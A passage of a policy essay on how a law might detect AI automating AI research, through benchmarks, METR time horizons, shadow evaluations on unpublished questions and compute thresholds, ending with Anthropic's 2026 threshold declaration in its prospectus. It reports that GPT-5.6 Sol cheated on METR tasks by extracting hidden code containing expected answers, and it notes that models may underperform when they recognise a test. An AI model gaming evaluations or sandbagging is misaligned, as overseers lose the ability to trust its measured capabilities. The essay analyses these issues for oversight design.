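METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. Several models then worked alone on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Newer models would probably do better, and METR calls its estimate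 of what the human work costs very uncertain. A drafter could still set the pass mark at the cost of a typical research project, so that a single number covers both ability and price.

### Fixed research tasks

Most tests of AI research use tasks with a known measure of success, so that a program can mark them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list many of these, and two other papers describe PaperBench and AIRS-Bench:

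- RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems on which agents and human experts compete under time limits. Most experts can make progress on one in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.
- In MLE-bench, agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle.
- In PostTrainBench, they train small language models to do well on question-answering tests.
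- In PaperBench, they replicate whole AI research papers from scratch, as *SEAR* (2026) describes.
- AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks from recent papers. Agents get 24 hours on one chip and no starting code, so they also have to come up with ideas, according to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026).

Agents have already beaten human experts on several tasks of this type, including the NanoGPT speedrun, where METR's agents had achieved little. Both results can be right because the test conditions differed. The successful agents ran a large-scale automated search and beat their project's own human baseline, whereas METR limited the budget and started from a recent record. A clause requiring AI to "beat human experts at the speedrun" would therefore need to specify the budget and the human result to beat.

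Tests can also involve human help that is easy to miss. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, according to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

A high score on a fixed task shows that an agent can build and run experiments, but is weak evidence that it can choose a question or recognise a dead end. Fixed tasks are therefore most useful as an inexpensive way to screen out agents that are unlikely to do research alone, before giving the rest a harder test.

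### Time horizons as a threshold

To estimate a time horizon, METR has models attempt many software tasks and fits a curve to their success rates:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two values imply a β of about 0.6, which would put the horizon at about 18 minutes for 90% reliability and about 20 seconds for 99%. The model would therefore pass a threshold of "eight-hour tasks" at 50% reliability but fall far short of it at 80%.

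Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used a more flexible curve to reanalyse results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A rate-based trigger that used time horizons would have the same problem as one that used index points of unequal size.

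The tasks are tidier than real research. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: programs score the tasks, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the horizon gives almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that can't complete tidy tasks is unlikely to manage messy ones. But his argument does count against using a horizon as proof that a model can do research on its own.

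### One model with three horizons

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over 40 hours? |
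|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If a law had set the trigger at a 40-hour working week, whether development stopped would have depended on the scoring rule.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. That is sensible for measuring useful work, but in a trigger it can understate a model's capability, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets a lower score. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks.

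A better rule would require the auditor to close the loophole and run the task again. If that is impossible, the auditor would have to decide using other evidence. METR did this informally for GPT-5.6 Sol when it relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. A model may also underperform when it recognises a test, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

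### The shortage of long tasks

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left the model's upper limit uncertain. METR's confidence interval at the time ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Companies' own tests have the same problem. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. Even if those tasks were a fair sample, two successes in three attempts would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Once a later model completes all three, the tasks can't show whether another model is better.

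Proving reliability takes many more tasks. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 80%, a model would have to complete 14 tasks in a row, or 29 for a rate above 90%. If each task takes an expert a month, just timing one expert on each would take 14 or 29 months of work.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports a new round of tests on public models. The tests added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer. Estimates are cheaper than timed trials, but any error in them carries over into the threshold. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best public models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

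At that rate, models would take about eleven months to pass the two-month horizon that the LessWrong critic of OpenAI's policy proposed as a stopping point. The critic had expected two years. But this projection holds only for tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trigger that relied on the horizon alone could fire while AI still lacked the judgement that autonomous research requires.

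### Trials on unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested that judgement directly with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central question of a good research paper that was not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The team ran two main trials with Claude Opus 4.8, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on how to detect a shift in the distribution of tabular data given to a model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, separate credit for chips, and full web access. The goal was to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS.

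The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the research was poor. The original authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the method it had been looking for did not exist. Neither spent half of its $3,000 budget. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents mostly responded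 by adding caveats.

A further run on the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in similar ways, which makes it less likely that the software caused the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. METR's tasks rarely involve a scarce resource, so they would not have revealed either weakness.

With only two questions, an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both one time in four, although such low scores suggest these agents were not close to succeeding. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. The team also could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.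 An auditor would need access to the unrestricted version of such a model.

The results are good evidence that these agents could run experiments but could not complete a research project, and weaker evidence that AI was far from speeding up its own development. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of that development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores, which agents are good at.

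Submitting AI-written papers to anonymous peer review would avoid biased graders but make the result depend more on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. A legal test that used peer review would have to count every submission.

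### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, a limit on human help or a cost.

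Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. Because OpenAI's definition of the milestone includes human direction, these facts don't contradict its claim, but reaching the milestone is not evidence of autonomous research.

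Naam's 15-minute horizon, at 80% reliability, comes from the same data. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam compares his estimate with a benchmark horizon of around four hours, about 16 times as long, which he derived from GPT-5.6 Sol's capability score.

Part of the gap comes from measurement. A researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded anyway, and some requests are ambiguous or impossible. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November), Naam adjusted newer OpenAI figures for bad requests and faulty tools and still got only 16 minutes. His figure for Google was about nine minutes. He also notes that METR's task times are based on generally skilled programmers, and that specialists may be up to ten times as fast. He now puts the gap for OpenAI at 33-fold, so that difference in speed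 would explain much of it but not all.

Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate how long AI can be left alone with real research. But his choice of 80% reliability exaggerates the contrast with week-long tasks, because the week-long figure is usually a 50% horizon. The second edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports an unaided success rate of 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, so the 50% horizon inside OpenAI was probably about two hours. That success rate had doubled from 23% in March, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13% to 35%.

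Success rates varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Analysis went better than building here, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found good engineering and poor judgement. The difference may arise because a request for analysis may be no more than a request for a chart, while OpenAI's infrastructure has to meet a higher standard than code for a single experiment. An average over such different tasks would be a poor threshold, since a company could raise the average by giving its agents more monitoring to do.

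OpenAI's method has another weakness for this purpose. An AI system classified the outcomes, and the September analysis left out any that the system was uncertain about. The excluded tasks probably include many whose results are hard to judge, and those tasks matter most for autonomous research.

### "Replace the staff" or "complete the project"

Companies' thresholds for full automation tend to describe AI that could replace the whole research staff. Such a threshold captures the danger, because AI that reached it could build its successor without people. But auditors cannot test for this directly without removing the staff, so they have to rely on opinion to decide whether an AI has reached the threshold.

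OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That is not far below the threshold in *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, which is reached when losing the agents would hurt more than losing half the staff. But the answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, and they measure how useful the agents are to people rather than whether the agents could do the research without people.

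A threshold that requires AI to complete a stated project is much easier to check. A clause might read:

*The condition is met if a model, given ten unpublished research questions and no human help, answers at least five to the satisfaction of the researchers who first studied them, within thirty days and at no more than those researchers' costs.*

On a ten-question test, a model with a true success rate of 30% would have about a 15% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 70% would have about a 95% chance. Ten trials the size of those Kirgis and colleagues ran would be affordable for a test that could halt a frontier developer. They would cost about $30,000 in model use and would also require chips and several days of each expert's time.

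The drafter would still have to define "no human help". Kirgis and colleagues intervened to repair a software fault, extend the deadline and request a more readable draft. Fixing software leaves the research to the agent, but commenting on a draft could supply the judgement the test is meant to measure. The test would also need new questions each time, since a company could train its models on old ones.

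Giving the AI a stated project doesn't test whether it can choose a research question. A drafter could fix this by naming only a field for some of the ten projects and having experts judge whether the question the AI chose was worth asking. The test would also miss a laboratory where AI greatly speeds up research while people still supply the judgement, so the trigger also needs a condition based on the pace of research, with either condition enough to set it off.

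The project test is therefore the better condition for a pause, although replacement better describes the law's purpose. A model would probably pass the test before it could replace a whole staff, which would leave some time to act.

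## Using computing power as a proxy

Testing whether a model can do research takes experts, unpublished questions and weeks of work. Measuring the computing power used to train it takes far less effort, so lawmakers have mostly based their AI thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This number would be a quick and inexpensive trigger for a pause, but it doesn't measure how much capability developers get from each operation, which a software explosion would change.

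### Counting operations

A developer can work out the total before training begins. For a standard language model, it is roughly

operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

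Outsiders can estimate the total number of operations in a training run from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month, while 1,000 chips would take eight years. Training at this scale therefore requires a huge data centre, which leaves traces in chip orders and electricity use.

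Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a ban could be enforced because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could find. Forethought points out that a laboratory can also see roughly how many chips a rival has and, as long as progress depends on chips, can rule out extremely rapid progress there. It loses that reassurance if software alone can drive progress.

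### What the thresholds set off

Existing laws use compute to decide who has reporting and safety duties. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses it to stop training:

| Rule | Training operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the European Commission, test and secure the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
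| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a transparency report and report serious safety incidents; with revenue above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10²² to 10²⁴ | An international coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Over 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model |

New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold as California's law. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds that Act's threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

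The draft would halt progress before AI could automate AI research, so nobody would have to detect the start of an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, exceed the limit, since they took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored sites. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. At the speed assumed above, they would take five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²². The cap on chips would therefore do much more to enforce the ban than to enforce the approval requirement.

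### How a fixed threshold drifts

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability. If the same capability takes a third as much compute as it did a year ago, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is the number of training operations multiplied by this efficiency, so better methods raise it even if developers use no more chips.

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ g^t after t years. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of g, and the table adds 6x as a middle value:

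| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Pretraining, small scale | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years |
| 2.5x | Pretraining, frontier scale | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |
| 3x | Pretraining | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 3.5x | Whole process of building a model | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 years |
| 6x | Illustrative | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
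| 10x | Whole process of building a model | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |

If training efficiency improves 3x a year, a model trained about two years from now with computing power just under the EU's threshold could match one trained today at California's threshold. The lowest and highest estimates of the efficiency gain over two years differ by a factor of 44.

Efficiency estimates differ so much partly because researchers don't observe efficiency directly. They calculate it as the growth in capability that training compute does not explain, and good data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. If analysts believe that a new model used as much compute as the last one when it used twice as much, they will overstate the efficiency gain by a factor of two. The estimates also depend on which capability is measured. The compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell about 700-fold between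 2019 and 2026, which averages 2.5x a year, but text prediction does not measure what models learn in later stages of training.

Efficiency has also grown faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Under a fixed cap on T, better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T, and capability stays at T². Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard ceiling, but a regulator should still measure drift at the size of the threshold instead of borrowing a figure from the frontier. At 3x a year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would match DeepSeek-R1 after 15 months. At 1.5x, it would take nearly three and a half years.

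Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their limit would become more capable over time, potentially much more. Their draft therefore lets the coalition change the limits, and it restricts research on algorithms.

AI-driven research would make the drift worse, so a fixed threshold would go out of date fastest during the intelligence explosion it is meant to detect. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, an efficiency gain of 3x a year would become 9x, and after two years 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had taken 10²⁶.

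Lawmakers can let officials revise the compute threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold to reflect better algorithms, and a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. Writing the threshold in effective compute, which adjusts computing power for algorithmic efficiency, would make the adjustment automatic, but developers and regulators would argue over which efficiency estimate to use.

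Anthropic once used effective compute this way. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, required new safety tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in a later example from the company, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. If the rate of progress doubled, it would take 3.8 months, so tests would have become more frequent as progress sped up. Anthropic dropped this trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. A calendar-based schedule is simpler to enforce, but at the doubled rate effective compute would grow ninefold between two reports six months apart.

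### What training compute misses

A trigger based on a count of operations would miss a software explosion, which needs no growth in training compute. It could miss even the threefold pace of software progress that Forethought considers dangerous.

More training compute no longer reliably indicates a better model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released about six months earlier, because OpenAI got better returns from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model. The EU and California both count later training stages towards their thresholds, so the shift to reinforcement learning does not by itself create a loophole.

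Neither law counts the compute used to run a finished model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on a test of command-line work, and 91.9% in a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. On a cybersecurity test, the same setting raised its score from 71.2% to 74.3%. These gains are modest, but they required no further training. Companies can use much more compute internally. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates that the compute they use to run their own models is something like 10,000 times what the public uses.

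A trigger based on training compute would have missed Anthropic's acceleration, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute. It could also raise false alarms, because a single unusually large training run can look like self-acceleration. Todd's early explanations for Claude Mythos included such a run. Rapid growth in training compute is not a warning sign in itself, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, long before AI could help with research.

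### Compute spent on experiments

Final training runs use a small part of a developer's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments used the other 90%. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies.

Experimental compute is most useful for interpreting a speed-up. If the pace of progress doubles while experimental compute grows at its usual rate, AI becomes a more likely cause. If experimental compute also jumps, progress may be faster simply because the company bought more compute. A trigger based on experimental compute alone would mostly detect chip purchases.

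The definition behind the 90% figure would also create a loophole if used in a law. Under this definition, any training that did not directly contribute to a public product counts as experimental. A company could train a full-sized model, keep it for internal research and record the whole run as an experiment. Anthropic's unreleased models, which provided much of the evidence of its acceleration, would have counted as experimental.

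### Compute spent on research agents

The compute that a company spends on AI agents doing research is closer to the feedback loop, and it should rise before better models appear. In the best-known example, the share of research compute that OpenAI devoted to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold, but OpenAI did not publish the share itself. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly matter, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would transform the laboratory. OpenAI cautions that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

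Over the same six months, agents' token use within the company grew only 22-fold. If both figures covered the same work, and total research compute did not shrink, the compute used per token must have grown at least 4.5-fold. More likely, the token count also covers teams such as sales and marketing, whose use may have grown more slowly. A drafter would have to specify both the unit of measurement and which staff's use counts.

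The amount of work agents do with a given amount of compute can also change. OpenAI says it gets more output from the same hardware through methods such as caching and better low-level code, and that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved several of these gains autonomously. If agents did twice as many tasks with half the compute per task, their total compute would stay the same. Agents can also use a lot of compute and achieve little, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in its trial on an unpublished research question.

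Cunningham and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of what level should cause alarm. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share S it spends on running agents measures how strongly its research depends on them. Improving the agents' underlying AI model by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about as much as increasing the number of agents by a fraction γ, which existing estimates put between 0.15 and 0.3. Each extra point therefore raises research effort by a fraction of about γ × S.

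If the returns parameter is 1, self-sustaining progress requires a rise of about 0.15 per point, so S would have to reach 0.15 ÷ γ, which is between 50% and 100% of the research budget. If the returns parameter is 2.1, S would have to reach about 25% to 50% of the budget.

This range is too wide for a legal threshold, and γ comes from older studies of different tasks and models. Cunningham and colleagues think agents probably still take a low share of the budget, but by this calculation, the 9% gain per point they derive from staff reports would require that share to be 30% to 60% already. Either the staff overstate their gains or the old estimates of γ are too small. Companies could help settle this by publishing S, for which no public data exist.

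### The ratio of agents to experiments

Dividing agent compute by experimental compute removes the effect of a growing stock of chips. Suppose a laboratory's research compute grows from 100 to 300 units in a year, and the share used by agents grows from 1 unit to 60. Compute for experiments then grows from 99 units to 240, and the ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.25. That would be evidence that the laboratory now values AI labour much more highly relative to further experiments.

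A falling ratio is harder to interpret. Agents might have become less useful, but they might also need less computing power to run, or be producing so many ideas that the laboratory needs more chips to test them. Research might be accelerating in the last two cases. Companies could also change the ratio by relabelling work. For example, a model generates its own attempts at problems during reinforcement learning, and a company could record that computation either as an agent's work or as part of an experiment.

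Forethought proposes a different ratio as a safeguard. A laboratory would use more than twice as much of its internal agent compute for alignment, meaning research to make AI behave as intended, as for improving capabilities. Forethought is least sure about this safeguard, partly because alignment and capabilities work are hard to separate.

The measures also differ in who could check them:

| Measure | Who could audit it | Main difficulty |
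|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Regulators with company logs, cloud providers, chip inspectors | It misses gains from software |
| Experiments | Accountants for total spending, an auditor inside the company for the breakdown | The company decides what to call an experiment |
| Research agents | An auditor inside the company | Research and other work may run on the same chips |
| Agents ÷ experiments | An auditor inside the company with both sets of logs | The company can relabel work |

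Inspectors under the draft by Scher and colleagues would first determine whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. That would not be enough to measure research agents, because a chip does much the same work whether an agent is doing research or serving a customer. An auditor with access like METR's at Anthropic, which included information about spending on agents, could measure them better.

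### Deciding who must measure and report

Compute is much better suited to deciding which developers must measure and report their speed-up than to triggering a pause. Setting the threshold too low would stop harmless research if it triggered a pause, but would only add paperwork for some developers if it triggered reporting. Drift in the compute needed for a given capability also matters less for reporting, because leading developers keep enlarging their training runs and will stay above a fixed threshold. To keep efficient smaller rivals within the rules, a drafter should prefer a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to one of 10²⁶, because the lower figure allows for about two years of drift at 3x a year.

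The duty should also apply to any developer whose total research compute passes a set amount, because a developer could improve its models through many experiments without any single run crossing the threshold. The developer's reports should separate the compute used for final training, experiments, research agents and serving customers, and state how many tokens the research agents produced. An auditor could then tell whether agent compute changed because the agents did more work or because each token took less compute.

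Forethought also proposes that developers forecast how much their own software progress will accelerate. A company might predict that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would triple its pace of software progress, and that one of 10²⁹ would increase it fivefold. Regulators could use these forecasts to decide what safety standards a developer must meet before it gets access to that much compute.

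## Deciding who declares the threshold met

Somebody has to decide whether the numbers in a developer's reports mean that AI has crossed the threshold. In the only public case, Anthropic assessed itself during 2026 against its own threshold, which is met if AI doubles the pace of the company's progress or could replace its research staff. METR reviewed two of the risk reports containing these assessments, and in November Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold.

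### The risk reports of February and August

In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

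METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Since February, its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It also wrote a second version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to match the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The verdict on the evidence is the same in that version.

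Anthropic's August report described the company as of 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

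Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to confirm a shortfall of 1.5%. A reader of the private version would have learned that the company might already have passed the threshold, while investors who read Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) in August learned that it was increasingly uncertain about the risks but did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

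In its review of 5 November, METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, thought the models probably had not. METR was firmer in criticising the public report, which it said "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted by ETV Bharat.

### What Anthropic told investors

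Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that does this in the United States must file a prospectus that describes its business and its risks. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which the company reported that model's tests and risks:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
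| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic explained in the second amendment that the determination reflected its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not its observations of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

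Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the most important finding the company had made under its safety policy first appeared in an amendment to a share-offering document. That amendment set a price of $70 to $78 a share for an offering worth up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

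That may not be a coincidence. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, which gives its lawyers a reason to disclose early. The US securities regulator can also ask for changes. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that companies often revise a prospectus in response to such requests, but may also do so because of new events or management's own choices. Outsiders therefore can't tell what prompted Anthropic's revision.

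Outsiders can't check the determination. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its forecasts for future models are among the material it redacted from METR's assessment.

### What changed in practice

Anthropic's policy does not require a pause when the threshold is met. The company's plans include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to look for threats from staff and from AI systems, and becoming better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outside hackers it pays to do so. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic had planned to take major steps on security and monitoring by the time it reached the threshold. In the November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports.

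Amodei described some practical changes in an essay on 30 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic had:

- delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment;
- held back new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse;
- barred each newly trained frontier model from helping to build future models for 14 days, except in safety work.

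It is hard to show that the determination caused any of this. Before declaring the threshold met, Anthropic had already disclosed in the October prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. It also released Mythos 5.2 the day before the declaration. Of the measures, the 14-day wait most directly slows the feedback loop, but it is short. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the wait.

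Critics quoted by Freedom Bunker suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The October disclosure already gave protecting the model from theft as the reason, which is evidence that the company didn't invent the explanation afterwards. But outsiders can't tell how long the delay would have been without safety concerns.

### How a company can stay below its own threshold

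The choice of baseline leaves room for judgement even when the policy appears to fix it. Anthropic compares its pace with, among other things, its fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. Suppose a company's models gained 14 points in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, and it released enough models each year for all three to count. If AI contributed little in 2025, the baseline is 18 points and the speed-up is 30 ÷ 18, or 1.7. If AI contributed significantly in 2025, the baseline is the 14 points from 2024 and the speed-up is 30 ÷ 14, or 2.1. The company therefore has to judge how much AI helped in 2025 before it can say whether its pace doubled in 2026.

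Anthropic had to make this kind of judgement in August, when it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. That opinion is reasonable, since METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. But a law should state the baseline as a number, so that later opinions about its causes cannot change it.

A company can also answer a question about its whole research effort with a finding about one model. Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because Mythos 5.2 may not meet the threshold even if the company's pace over several models does. Until 10 November, though, investors read that no current model had exceeded the threshold, which was weak reassurance because a doubled pace is a property of a series of models. A pause trigger should therefore apply to the developer. If it applied to each model separately, a developer could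 stay below it indefinitely as long as each new model was only a little better than the last.

A company that wrote its own policy can rewrite it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the research threshold, the dates reports cover, the scope of redactions, and the review arrangements. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time. There are good reasons to revise a definition that nobody has used before, and Anthropic had found this one hard to apply. A law could allow improvements but require the auditor to apply both the old and the new wording at the next assessment, so that the public would see any case where only the old wording triggers a pause.

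Companies may also keep more than one set of rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticisms with examples of costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos. Those examples are evidence of good intentions, but an auditor still wouldn't know from them which document to enforce.

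Moving work to another legal entity would be harder to notice. Suppose a developer lets an affiliate use its best unreleased model for research and buys the results. The affiliate trains no frontier models, so the law does not cover it. Humans do most of the developer's remaining research, so AI's measured share falls although the research itself has not changed. The law can prevent this by defining a developer's research to include any that uses its unreleased models or that it buys. It could not cover a company in another country without an agreement between the governments.

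### Redactions and the reasons for them

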